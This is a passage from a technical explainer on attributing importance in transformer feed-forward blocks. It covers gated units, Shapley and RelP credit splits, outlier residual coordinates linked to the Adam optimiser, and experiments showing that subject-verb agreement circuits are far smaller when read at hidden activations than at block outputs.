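With a zero baseline, units also rank in the same order at $g$, $u$ and $h$, because the half rule makes each unit's scores at $g$ and $u$ exactly half its score at $h$. A fixed cut-off, however, has to be halved at $g$ or $u$. In their study of state capitals, Arora and colleagues kept the units that scored at least 0.5% of the metric at $h$, so the equivalent cut-off at $g$ or $u$ would be 0.25%.

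### Is an equal split the right one?

Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each input's share is the amount it adds when switched on, averaged over all possible orders. Both inputs start at zero. If the gate is switched on first, it adds nothing because $u$ is still zero, and the up value then adds −5.28. The reverse order swaps these amounts, so each input averages −2.64. Their general rule for a product of $N$ factors gives each factor $1/N$ of the relevance.

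The total can be right without equal shares. Freezing all of $\text{SiLU}(g)$ would give the up value the full −5.28 and the gate nothing, and the total would still be right. Arora and colleagues do the same in attention, freezing the attention weights and giving all the credit to the values. Achtibat and colleagues split the credit in attention too.

The result of the $1/N$ rule can also depend on how the unit is coded. The same unit can also be written as a product of three factors, $\sigma(g)$, $g$ and $u$. If each gets a third of the credit and the first two both pass their shares back to $g$, the gate receives −3.52 and the up value −1.76. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* objects to this kind of failure of implementation invariance. Freezing $\sigma(g)$ avoids it here, because the credit is then split between only two factors.

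Conductance needs no rule for products, because it follows both inputs along a path. As the path parameter $\alpha$ increases, the product rule from calculus splits the change in $h$ into two parts:

$$\frac{dh}{d\alpha} = \text{SiLU}'(g)\,u\,\frac{dg}{d\alpha} + \text{SiLU}(g)\,\frac{du}{d\alpha}.$$

The first part belongs to the gate and the second to the up value. They add up to the change in $h$ at every step, so the gate and up scores always sum to the score at $h$. If $g$ and $u$ grow from zero in proportion to each other, the gate scores −2.94 and the up value −2.34. If the gate reaches its final value before the up value leaves zero, the gate scores 0 and the up value −5.28. In a real model, the path of the input determines how $g$ and $u$ change, so conductance can rank units differently at $g$ and $u$.

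### Patching one input or both

Patching a unit before the nonlinearity gives the same result as patching it after in a plain block, but in a gated block this holds only if the researcher patches both linear inputs. Suppose the unit has $g' = 1$ and $u' = 1$ on a contrasting input, so its activation there is 0.73.

| Values taken from the contrasting input | New $h$ | Change in $h$ |
|---|---|---|
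| Gate value only | −2.19 | +3.09 |
| Up value only | 1.76 | +7.05 |
| Both, or $h$ itself | 0.73 | +6.02 |

The separate effects add up to 10.14, but the joint effect is 6.02. The joint effect minus that sum is −4.12, which is the change in $\text{SiLU}(g)$, −1.03, times the change in $u$, 4. Because $\text{SiLU}(g)$ and $u$ are multiplied, the effect of changing one depends on the other's value. Lowering $g$ from 2 to 1 raises $h$ by 3.09 when $u$ is −3 but lowers it by 1.03 when $u$ is 1.

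Patching the gate alone therefore tests a narrower claim than patching the unit, and so does patching the up value $u$ alone. If only the gate differs between two model inputs, patching $u$ has no effect, even though the unit may have switched from silent to strongly active.

The half rule is also less convincing with a contrasting input. Shapley values, which average over the two orders, now give −1.03 to the gate and −4.99 to the up value, taking actual value minus baseline. These shares are far from equal and total −6.02. RelP with the half rule gives −1.32 and −3.52, which total only −4.84. The scores at $g$ and $u$ are no longer fixed fractions of the score at $h$, so the three points can rank units differently. Arora and colleagues' experiments with paired inputs avoid this problem by reading at $h$.

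Zero ablation is simpler because setting $g$, $u$ or $h$ to zero makes the activation zero, so the metric changes by the same amount at all three points. The effects at $g$ and $u$ also don't sum to the effect at $h$, because removing either input removes the whole product.

Mean ablation has no such guarantee. Suppose the unit has $g = 2$ on every input, while $u$ is −3 on half of them and 3 on the rest. Both $h$ and $u$ average 0, so mean ablation at either one sets the unit's activation to 0 on every input. Mean ablation at $g$ changes nothing, because $g$ already equals its mean.

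### Four combinations of signs

SiLU is positive for an open gate ($g > 0$) and slightly negative for a closed one. The up value can be positive or negative in both cases, so a unit's activation can take either sign in two ways.

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that separates the four cases. They ran OLMo-7B, an open model with gated blocks, on just over 20 million tokens of text. For every hidden unit, they counted how often each case occurred and saved the strongest examples of each. The table shows their results for last-layer unit 9634, whose value vector points towards the word "again".

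| Gate | Up value | Activation $h$ | What they found for unit 9634 |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | positive | positive | up to 3.48; no obvious pattern |
| open | negative | negative | 67.7% of tokens; down to −5.12; the next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| closed | positive | negative | no obvious pattern |
| closed | negative | positive | 17.34% of tokens; up to 1.58; "again" is often the next word, or a plausible one |

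The closed-gate case in the last row is the easiest to interpret. It often occurs on "once", as in "once again", where the model already ranks "again" highly and the unit raises it further. A list of the unit's highest activations would omit these examples, because activations with an open gate reach 3.48. The list would start with "door" followed by "often" and the end of "volcanoes" followed by "body". A researcher with that list would probably call the unit uninterpretable.

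A unit can therefore be active even when its gate is closed. $\text{SiLU}(g)$ can't go below −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 with a closed gate requires an up value below about −5.6. Gradient times activation at $g$ would be particularly unreliable for these tokens, because its sign depends on whether $g$ is above or below −1.28.

A label based only on $g$ misses different information. It shows whether the gate is open but not whether the unit adds or subtracts its value vector. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe another OLMo-7B unit, whose gate opens when the model isn't already predicting "when". The unit promotes "when" if the residual stream suggests a word about time and suppresses it further otherwise. The gate is open in both cases, so the up value determines whether the unit promotes or suppresses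 "when".

The sign of $h$ also depends on convention. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of a unit's up weights and its value vector leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, because $u$ and $h$ change sign and so does the vector that $h$ multiplies. In their 2025 paper, for example, unit 9634 has a value vector that points away from "again" and a negative activation in the "once again" cases. In their 2026 paper, both signs are reversed. Attribution scores don't change, because the gradients at $u$ and $h$ reverse along with the values. Labels need more care, because a sign in a label depends on the convention in the stored weights. Arora and colleagues, for example, call one of their units for state capitals "L23/N8079-", where the minus sign records a negative activation. The minus sign also doesn't distinguish an open gate with a negative up value from a closed gate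 with a positive one.

The gate's sign has no such freedom. $\text{SiLU}(-g)$ isn't $-\text{SiLU}(g)$, so nobody can reverse the gate weights and repair the damage elsewhere.

### Why a unit fired, and what it did

To explain why a unit wrote the amount $h$, a researcher has to attribute $g$ and $u$. With the normalisation fixed, each splits exactly into contributions from the earlier components, as $z$ does in a plain block, but $h$ doesn't.

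Suppose just two components feed the example unit.

| Component | Contribution to $g$ | Contribution to $u$ | Share of $h$ under the half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 1.8 | −0.3 | −2.64 |
| Earlier hidden unit | 0.2 | −2.7 | −2.64 |

The half rule averages each component's share of $g$ and its share of $u$. Both components get 50%, so the score doesn't distinguish them. The separate readings show that the attention head opened the gate and the earlier unit supplied most of the negative up value. Both are necessary, since $h$ would be −0.30 without the head and −0.46 without the earlier unit.

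Tracing only one input explains just part of what a unit does. Knittel and Pfister tested only the gate value in Qwen, so their selected components explain how far a unit's gate opens but not whether the unit adds or subtracts its value vector.

The two inputs usually detect different things. Gerstner and Schütze compared the gate and up weights of hidden units in 12 gated models and found that most pairs are close to perpendicular. But perpendicular weights can still detect a single concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, and both have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with $(1, 1)$. A unit with these as its gate and up weights has an open gate and a positive up value only if both coordinates of its input are positive. If both sets of weights were $(1, 0)$, a positive first coordinate would be enough. One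 OLMo-7B unit checks for the word "well" with both its gate and up weights and promotes the word when the two checks agree, most strongly after "Oh" in places where "Oh, well" would make sense.

They chose these case studies from units in the last layers that promote or suppress a specific set of tokens, and they acknowledge that this could count as cherry-picking. Units in earlier layers may not have such clear pairs of conditions.

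Interpreting the weights also requires activations. Gerstner and Schütze classify a unit as enrichment if its value vector points in the same direction as its up weights, and as depletion if it points the opposite way. Unit 9634 is a depletion unit by its weights, so it should weaken the direction it detects. In the "once again" cases it strengthens "again" instead, because a closed gate reverses the sign of the unit's output.

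Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, explain why this can happen. They describe what a unit responds to by the gradient of its activation with respect to the block's input. For a gated unit this is

$$\text{SiLU}'(g)\,u\,w_{\text{gate}} + \text{SiLU}(g)\,w_{\text{up}},$$

where $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ are the unit's two rows of input weights. In the example it is $-3.27\,w_{\text{gate}} + 1.76\,w_{\text{up}}$. Both coefficients change from token to token, and the second is negative whenever the gate is closed. In the plain GELU models that Oh and colleagues trained, the corresponding coefficient was positive on average for nearly every unit, so the weights alone gave the right sign. In a gated model they may not.

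Data from GLUScope suggest that this affects more than a few unusual units. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between how closely a unit's value vector aligns with its up weights and how often its gate is open. Units that look most like enrichment units therefore tend to have closed gates more often. When their gates are closed, they write the opposite of what their weights suggest, though usually in small amounts.

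## What changes across the output projection

The output projection mixes all the hidden activations $h$ into each coordinate of the block output $m$, so moving the reading point from $h$ to $m$ means scoring output coordinates rather than hidden neurons. With gradient times activation, the scores have the same total at either point.

### The same total, divided differently

Write $q = \partial y/\partial m$ for the gradient of the metric with respect to the block output. Since $m = W_{\text{out}}h$, the chain rule gives $W_{\text{out}}^\top q$ as the gradient with respect to $h$. With a zero baseline, the scores of all the hidden units add up to

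$$h^\top (W_{\text{out}}^\top q) = (W_{\text{out}}h)^\top q = m^\top q,$$

which is also the sum of the scores of all the output coordinates. If the output projection has a bias, the total at $m$ includes an extra term for it. The extra term disappears with a contrasting input as the baseline, because the bias is the same on both inputs.

The equality also holds for other methods. Arora and colleagues point out that integrated gradients (IG) and RelP give equal scores on a linear function, because its gradient is constant. If IG moves the whole layer along a straight path in $h$, $m$ also follows a straight path, so the totals match at every step.

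A small block with three hidden units and two output coordinates shows how the two readings divide the total. Its activations are 2, 1 and 3, its value vectors are $(1, 1)$, $(2, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the gradient is $q = (0.5, 1)$. Each cell of the table is the product of an activation, an output weight and a component of $q$.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score at $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
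| Output coordinate 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **2** |
| Output coordinate 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | **4** |
| Score at $h$ | **3** | **0** | **3** | **6** |

The scores at $h$ are the table's column sums, and the scores at $m$ are its row sums. Unit 2 scores 0 at $h$ because its effects through the two coordinates cancel. At $m$, those same effects raise the score of coordinate 1 and lower the score of coordinate 2. The same table for one block of Llama 3.1 8B would have about 59 million cells.

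Patching all of $h$ has the same effect as patching all of $m$, but patching one hidden unit differs from patching one output coordinate. Patching one hidden unit shifts $m$ along that unit's value vector, which can change every coordinate. Patching one coordinate of $m$ changes only that coordinate, a shift that usually no single hidden unit could produce. The size of that shift combines a small part of every unit's change.

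### Losing track of the units

The scores at $m$ don't show which hidden units were active. Suppose three units have value vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The block output is $(1, 1)$ if only the first two are active, each at 1, or if only the third is active at 1. With a gradient of $(1, 1)$, the scores at $m$ are $(1, 1)$ in both cases, while the scores at $h$ are $(1, 1, 0)$ in the first case and $(0, 0, 2)$ in the second.

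This ambiguity is large in a real block because a linear map from 14,336 coordinates to 4,096 has at least 10,240 independent directions in which $h$ can change without changing $m$.

The block computes $h$ from an input with only 4,096 coordinates, so it doesn't produce every pattern of hidden activations. The block output might therefore be enough, in principle, to work out which pattern occurred. This is unnecessary in practice, because anyone who can run the model can record $h$ directly. Multiplying the gradient at $m$ by the output weights then gives the gradient at $h$, and with it the score of every hidden unit.

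### Which reading gives fewer nodes?

It might seem that $m$ should give smaller circuits, since it has fewer coordinates. Two toy cases show that it can go either way.

In one example, a single hidden unit has activation 2 and an output weight of 0.5 to each of four output coordinates, so $m = (1, 1, 1, 1)$. If the gradient at each coordinate is 1, the unit scores 4 at $h$ and each coordinate scores 1 at $m$. In another, four hidden units each have activation 1 and an output weight of 1 to the same coordinate, so $m = (4, 0, 0, 0)$. If the gradient is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, each unit scores 1 at $h$ and that coordinate scores 4 at $m$.

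| Case | Nonzero scores at $h$ | Nonzero scores at $m$ | Nonzero scores at $m$ after a rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit writes to four coordinates | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Four units write to one coordinate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The last column uses a rotation that turns $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ into $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ into $(2, 2, 2, 2)$. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change what a model computes, but here it swaps the two cases' node counts at $m$ and leaves their counts at $h$ unchanged.

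Which reading is sparser depends on how many hidden units carry a behaviour and how their value vectors lie relative to the output coordinates. If those coordinates are arbitrary, a value vector should spread over most of them. Elhage and colleagues estimate that each coordinate then gets about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a feature's magnitude, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. For Llama 3.1 8B that is 1/64. A behaviour that a few hidden units carry would then resemble the unit that writes to four coordinates, but with many more coordinates. That would fit the smaller circuits that Arora and colleagues found at $h$. But if training lines value vectors up with individual coordinates, the reading at $m$ could be just as sparse.

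### Some residual coordinates are not ordinary

In trained models, some residual coordinates have much larger values than others. Tim Dettmers had reported coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other, and Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a 2023 study of a 200-million-parameter model. They counted any value beyond ±6 as an outlier and found that a typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates.

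They also wanted a measure that didn't rely on a threshold, and chose kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]\right)^2}.$$

Here the average runs over the coordinates of one token's vector, and $\mu$ is their mean. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Adding one coordinate with a value of 20 to 4,095 normally distributed ones with a standard deviation of 1 raises the kurtosis to about 35. A kurtosis well above 3 therefore suggests a privileged basis. A kurtosis of 3 is weaker evidence against one, because features could line up with coordinates and still produce normally distributed values.

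The model's kurtosis was far above 3 in its own coordinates but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Making the normalisation step treat all directions alike didn't remove the heavy tails, and may have made them slightly heavier.

Elhage and colleagues then trained two models with fixed rotations built in. The first used the same rotation wherever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the vectors were heavy-tailed again once the model rotated them back for use inside the layers. The second used a different rotation for every read and write, and its vectors were only slightly heavy-tailed, even inside the layers. The outliers thus seem to form in the coordinates that the layers compute in, and mainly when many layers share those coordinates.

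#### The role of the optimiser

The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser that most developers use to train language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. This evens out the step sizes across weights, so the direction of a step depends on the choice of coordinates.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is $(1, 0.01)$. Plain gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first coordinate, while Adam's first step is in the direction $(1, 1)$. If we first rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about $(0.70, 0.71)$, and Adam again steps in the direction $(1, 1)$. In the original coordinates, however, that step changes only the first weight. Gradient descent would take the same step in both cases.

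Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, because they had reached that explanation by ruling out others. Caples and Neuhaus tested it directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum, whose updates don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The SGD model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so too little training can't explain why it lacked outliers. They call the result conclusive, but it comes from one very small model.

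Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a larger set of comparisons on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, an optimiser that rotates the gradients with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the update back. Their modified softmax lets an attention head attend to nothing. The normalisation step had either one learned scale per coordinate or a single scale for the whole vector. Kurtosis here has its ordinary definition, under which a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

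| Optimiser | Softmax | Normalisation scale | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | modified | per coordinate | 26.6 | 230.4 |
| Adam | modified | single | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | modified | single | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | modified | single | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | modified | single | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | single | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary | single | 27.3 | 323.0 |
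| OrthoAdam | modified | per coordinate | 26.7 | 380.9 |

The OrthoAdam model with the modified softmax and a single scale shows no sign of outliers, and its perplexity is close to Adam's. This is stronger evidence that Adam is a cause than the SGD runs provide, since those trained for eight times as long as the others. But Adam isn't the only cause, because the outliers return even under OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax or per-coordinate scales (last two rows).

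In longer runs with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis on later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but on the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4. Adam therefore seems to explain most of the outliers throughout a text, while the extreme values on the first token seem more related to attention.

Newer optimisers may weaken the effect. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that Muon, like gradient descent, respects the rotational symmetry of a simple two-matrix model, while Adam and RMSProp don't. But developers who use Muon typically still use Adam for embeddings and biases (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), a study of distillation and quantisation, found only small differences in activation kurtosis, which was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about equal on two.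 A model trained with Muon may therefore still have outlier coordinates.

### Is a large coordinate a meaningful unit?

A few residual coordinates take extreme values, called massive activations, on a few tokens, usually including the first. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these activations through several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer writes them into the residual stream, where they stay until the feed-forward block of the 31st layer cancels them by writing nearly opposite values.

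The hidden units behind the effect have gate and up weights that are almost parallel. On the affected tokens, SiLU hardly changes the gate value, so each of these units computes roughly the square of a single dot product. The down projection then multiplies this result by unusually large weights and adds it to several output coordinates. Those coordinates all respond to nearly the same input direction, so they rise together in almost fixed ratios.

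This resembles the toy case of one unit writing to four coordinates. Scoring at $m$ would produce separate nodes for several large coordinates, although they have a common cause. A coordinate that is large in the residual stream also may not be large in a particular block's output. Sun and colleagues found that the values the blocks in between add to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations.

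Massive activations are also nearly constant across inputs, so their scores depend heavily on the baseline. If a coordinate has the value 500 on both "The parents" and "The parent", and its gradient is 0.002, it scores 1.0 against a zero baseline and 0 against the contrasting input. Hidden units can have this problem too. In their zero-baseline case studies, Arora and colleagues removed 12 hidden units by hand because these units appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions.

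There is good evidence that some outlier coordinates have a function:

- *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as implicit biases for attention, which don't form if the architecture supplies explicit ones.
- *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier coordinates in the last layer push the model towards frequent words. The other coordinates can together outweigh them when a different word fits better.
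- In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with up to 290 million parameters got a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outliers formed again inside it.

Kaul and colleagues' hypothesis that outlier coordinates are optimiser artefacts with no meaningful feature behind them therefore looks too strong. The coordinates may still be dispensable, since Sun and colleagues could suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. Their functions are also generic, such as supplying a constant or favouring common words, so a coordinate that does this on nearly every input explains little about why a model predicted "are" rather than "is".

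High kurtosis also doesn't show that the hundreds or thousands of ordinary coordinates have separate meanings. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features learned by sparse autoencoders align with the outlier coordinates, but they give no measurements and leave the question for future work. Rotating the trained model would spread each outlier over many coordinates without changing any prediction. The outlier's direction could still matter, but a score for a single coordinate would no longer identify it.

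### How well gradients track patching at the block output

The accuracy of a score at $m$ is a separate question from whether the coordinates of $m$ are meaningful. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared real patching with attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the difference, and with RelP, which replaces the gradient with a propagation coefficient.

They used 100 pairs of prompts built from templates such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", where the model must predict the final name. The patch prompt swaps the roles of the two names, and the metric is the difference between the two possible answers' logits. They scored the residual stream, the attention outputs and the feed-forward block outputs, and summed the scores over the coordinates of each vector. The table gives the correlation of these sums with the effects of real patching, where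 1 is perfect agreement up to scale. AP stands for attribution patching.

| Model | Block output: AP | RelP | Attention output: AP | RelP | Residual stream: AP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
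| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

The gap between attribution patching and RelP is widest at the block outputs of GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching has a correlation of 0.006 and RelP 0.956. An ordinary gradient is practically useless there, although it does well at the block outputs of Gemma2-2B. The two methods are usually close for attention outputs, and attribution patching is slightly ahead in GPT-2 Small.

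Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite two explanations from Nanda for the failures of attribution patching. The residual stream has large values and passes through a nonlinear normalisation step, which disrupts linear estimates. The first feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small also works like an extension of the token embedding, where linear estimates are unstable. RelP freezes the normalisation, which removes one of these sources of error from the backward pass.

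RelP's advantage may not carry over fully to large models. For all three components, its correlation is lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the table and the closest in size to Llama 3.1 8B, which Arora and colleagues used. However, these low correlations may not apply to Arora and colleagues' version of RelP, because they freeze the attention weights and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't.

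The block-output results don't show whether $m$ or $h$ is the better place to read attributions, because these scores are sums over whole vectors. The summed scores and the effects of patching the whole vector are the same at $m$ and $h$, so the correlations would have been the same too.

Attribution scores can add up to the right total and still be wrong for individual hidden units. For example, if two units have true effects of 3 and −1, scores of 1 and 1 give the right total but are wrong for both units. Attribution patching may also do better on single units than 0.006 suggests, because patching one hidden unit usually changes the block output much less than patching the whole block, and gradients are more accurate for small changes.

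## Experiments comparing activations with block outputs

Marks and colleagues built circuits for subject-verb agreement from SAE features and from neurons, and found that the neuron circuits needed to be far larger. In the first version of their paper, from March 2024, they tested Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They added Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, in the 2025 version.

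| Model | SAE nodes that explain most of the behaviour | Neurons that explain half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

Marks and colleagues had SAEs for the attention outputs, the feed-forward block outputs and the residual stream. They built the neuron circuits in this comparison by replacing the SAE features with the plain coordinates of those vectors. A footnote defines a neuron as any direction along a coordinate axis, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. The rotation argument implies that little would make features line up with these coordinates, so it isn't very surprising that learned directions did better. The comparison didn't include hidden units, so it doesn't show how they would have done.

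Two other results also do not concern the vector between the projections. Crowdworkers rated the SAE features of Pythia-70M as much more interpretable than its neurons. Ablating a few SAE nodes removed the model's ability to do the task, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

### How the comparison works

Arora and colleagues extended this code to read the hidden activations $h$ as well as the block output $m$. They tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the same four tasks.

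| Task | Example | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each example is paired with one in which the noun that controls the verb has the opposite grammatical number. For each task, Arora and colleagues computed attribution scores on 300 such pairs and averaged them. They kept the $k$ highest-scoring nodes, mean-ablated the rest, and measured the difference between the two verbs' logits on 40 new pairs. Repeating this for many values of $k$ shows how large a circuit must be to preserve the logit difference.

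Two measures describe how good a circuit is. Let $y(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model $M$, $y(\varnothing)$ the average with every node ablated, and $y(C)$ the average when only the nodes in the circuit $C$ keep their real values. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserves:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{y(C) - y(\varnothing)}{y(M) - y(\varnothing)}.$$

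Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit:

$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{y(M \setminus C) - y(\varnothing)}{y(M) - y(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. This measure is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients (IG), which means that the scores add up to the right total.

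Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, which falls to 0.5 when we ablate every node. If a circuit alone gives 3.65, its faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9. If ablating only the circuit leaves 0.85, its completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1.

Faithfulness alone can't detect a backup mechanism. If two separate groups of units can each produce the right verb, a circuit containing only one of them has faithfulness 1. Ablating that circuit leaves the other group working, so its completeness is also 1.

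The measures are on the same scale at $h$ and $m$. Mean-ablating all of $h$ also sets $m$ to its average value, so $y(\varnothing)$ is the same for both, as is $y(M)$. Faithfulness therefore goes from 0 to 1 at both as $k$ grows, and only the number of nodes needed can differ. The residual stream and the attention outputs don't share this scale, because ablating all of their coordinates removes different information.

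Arora and colleagues appear to have tested each vector separately while the rest of the model ran normally, so a circuit of hidden units would not have needed to include nodes from the attention blocks. The neuron circuits of Marks and colleagues also had to include nodes from the attention outputs and the residual stream, although the evaluation skipped the first third of each circuit. The node counts in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

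### Results with integrated gradients

With IG as the attribution method, circuits at $h$ were about 100 times smaller than circuits at $m$, averaged over the four tasks. The widths of the vectors don't explain this difference, since $h$ is wider than $m$. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" is six tokens long, including a start marker, which gives about 2.75 million nodes at $h$ and 790,000 at $m$. If a circuit needed 1,000 nodes at $h$, or 0.04% of the total, the matching circuit at $m$ would have about 100,000 nodes, or 13%.

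The result suggests that agreement in Llama resembles the earlier toy case, where one hidden unit writes to four coordinates, except that in Llama a few hidden units each write to very many coordinates.

Arora and colleagues also looked for circuits without paired inputs. They gave the attribution method only the original sentences and used zero as the baseline for every node. Circuits at $h$ again needed far fewer nodes than circuits at the other vectors, whether they tested the circuits with mean ablation or zero ablation.

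This setting was meant to be closer to ordinary text, where a researcher often can't construct a matching pair. It only partly achieved this, because the sentences still came from the four templates and the metric still compared the correct verb with a wrong verb chosen in advance.

The Llama result also held in two Gemma models. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits at $h$ were again about 100 times smaller than circuits at $m$. In Gemma-2-9B, Arora and colleagues describe them as significantly smaller but don't give a factor.

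A factor of 100 would also roughly account for the earlier results on Gemma-2-2B. Dividing the 50,000 neurons of Marks and colleagues by 100 gives 500, their number of SAE nodes. This comparison is rough, because the 50,000 neurons include coordinates of other vectors and explain only half of the behaviour.

### What a better attribution method adds

For Llama, Arora and colleagues used SAEs with eight times as many features as the vector has coordinates. With IG, the SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than the circuits of hidden units at $h$. Replacing IG with RelP, the one-pass relevance method, removed this difference for the SAEs on the block outputs. About 200 hidden units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

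| Nodes | With IG | With RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of $m$ | about 100 times as many as at $h$ | better than with IG |
| Hidden units at $h$ | somewhat more than SAE features | about 200 for nearly perfect scores |
| SAE features of $m$ | fewest | slightly better than with IG |

RelP made no improvement for the SAEs on the residual stream. With unpaired inputs, it again needed fewer hidden units than IG.

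Changing the reading point therefore seems to matter much more than changing the method. Moving from $m$ to $h$ while keeping IG reduced the number of nodes by a factor of 100. Switching from IG to RelP at $h$ closed what Arora and colleagues describe as a modest remaining gap, though they don't give a factor for this step.

The factor of 100 may not hold for other methods, though. A circuit can be large because the behaviour involves many nodes, or because the scores rank the nodes badly and the circuit includes irrelevant ones. RelP also improved the circuits at $m$, so bad rankings probably explain some of their size under IG.

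RelP's advantage is less clear for larger components. Arora and colleagues also ran it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, whose circuits are made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Its score is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. Over five tasks on Llama 3.1, RelP and ordinary attribution patching both averaged 0.08, IG-inputs 0.10 and IG-activations 0.16. This tie suggests that RelP's benefit in the agreement experiments comes from ranking small units, or from something particular to those tasks.

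A circuit with few nodes can still have far too many connections for a person to read. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring hidden units, which have up to 500,000 possible connections between them. They scored each connection by RelP and kept the strongest. RelP did better than IG-inputs here, but it still took about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

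### Where the high scores are

Arora and colleagues examined the IG scores to find out why circuits at $h$ are smaller. The scores at $h$ had a wider spread than those at the other vectors, with more extreme values. Since the method keeps the highest-scoring nodes first, a few very high scores can account for most of the effect.

The wider spread at $h$ is surprising given the number of nodes. The totals at $h$ and $m$ are the same, but $h$ has 3.5 times as many nodes, so its average score must be 3.5 times smaller. For the spread to be wider, the scores at $h$ must include large values that stand out from the rest, or large positive and negative values that cancel in the total. Each coordinate of $m$ adds up small parts of many units' effects, which tends to average out such differences.

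The high scores also come from different layers. Arora and colleagues took the top 100, 1,000 and 10,000 nodes for each vector and counted how many were in each layer:

- At $h$, the nodes were spread fairly evenly over the model's depth.
- At $m$, nearly all of them were in the last two layers.
- In the residual stream, they leaned towards the later layers.
- For the attention outputs, a few scattered layers had unusually many.

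A middle layer's contribution probably comes from a few hidden units, which score high enough at $h$ to enter the circuit. At $m$, the same contribution is divided among thousands of coordinates, so each one scores too low to be included even if the block matters. A small circuit at $m$ would then mostly show the last step, in which the model chooses the verb, and leave out how it kept track of the subject.

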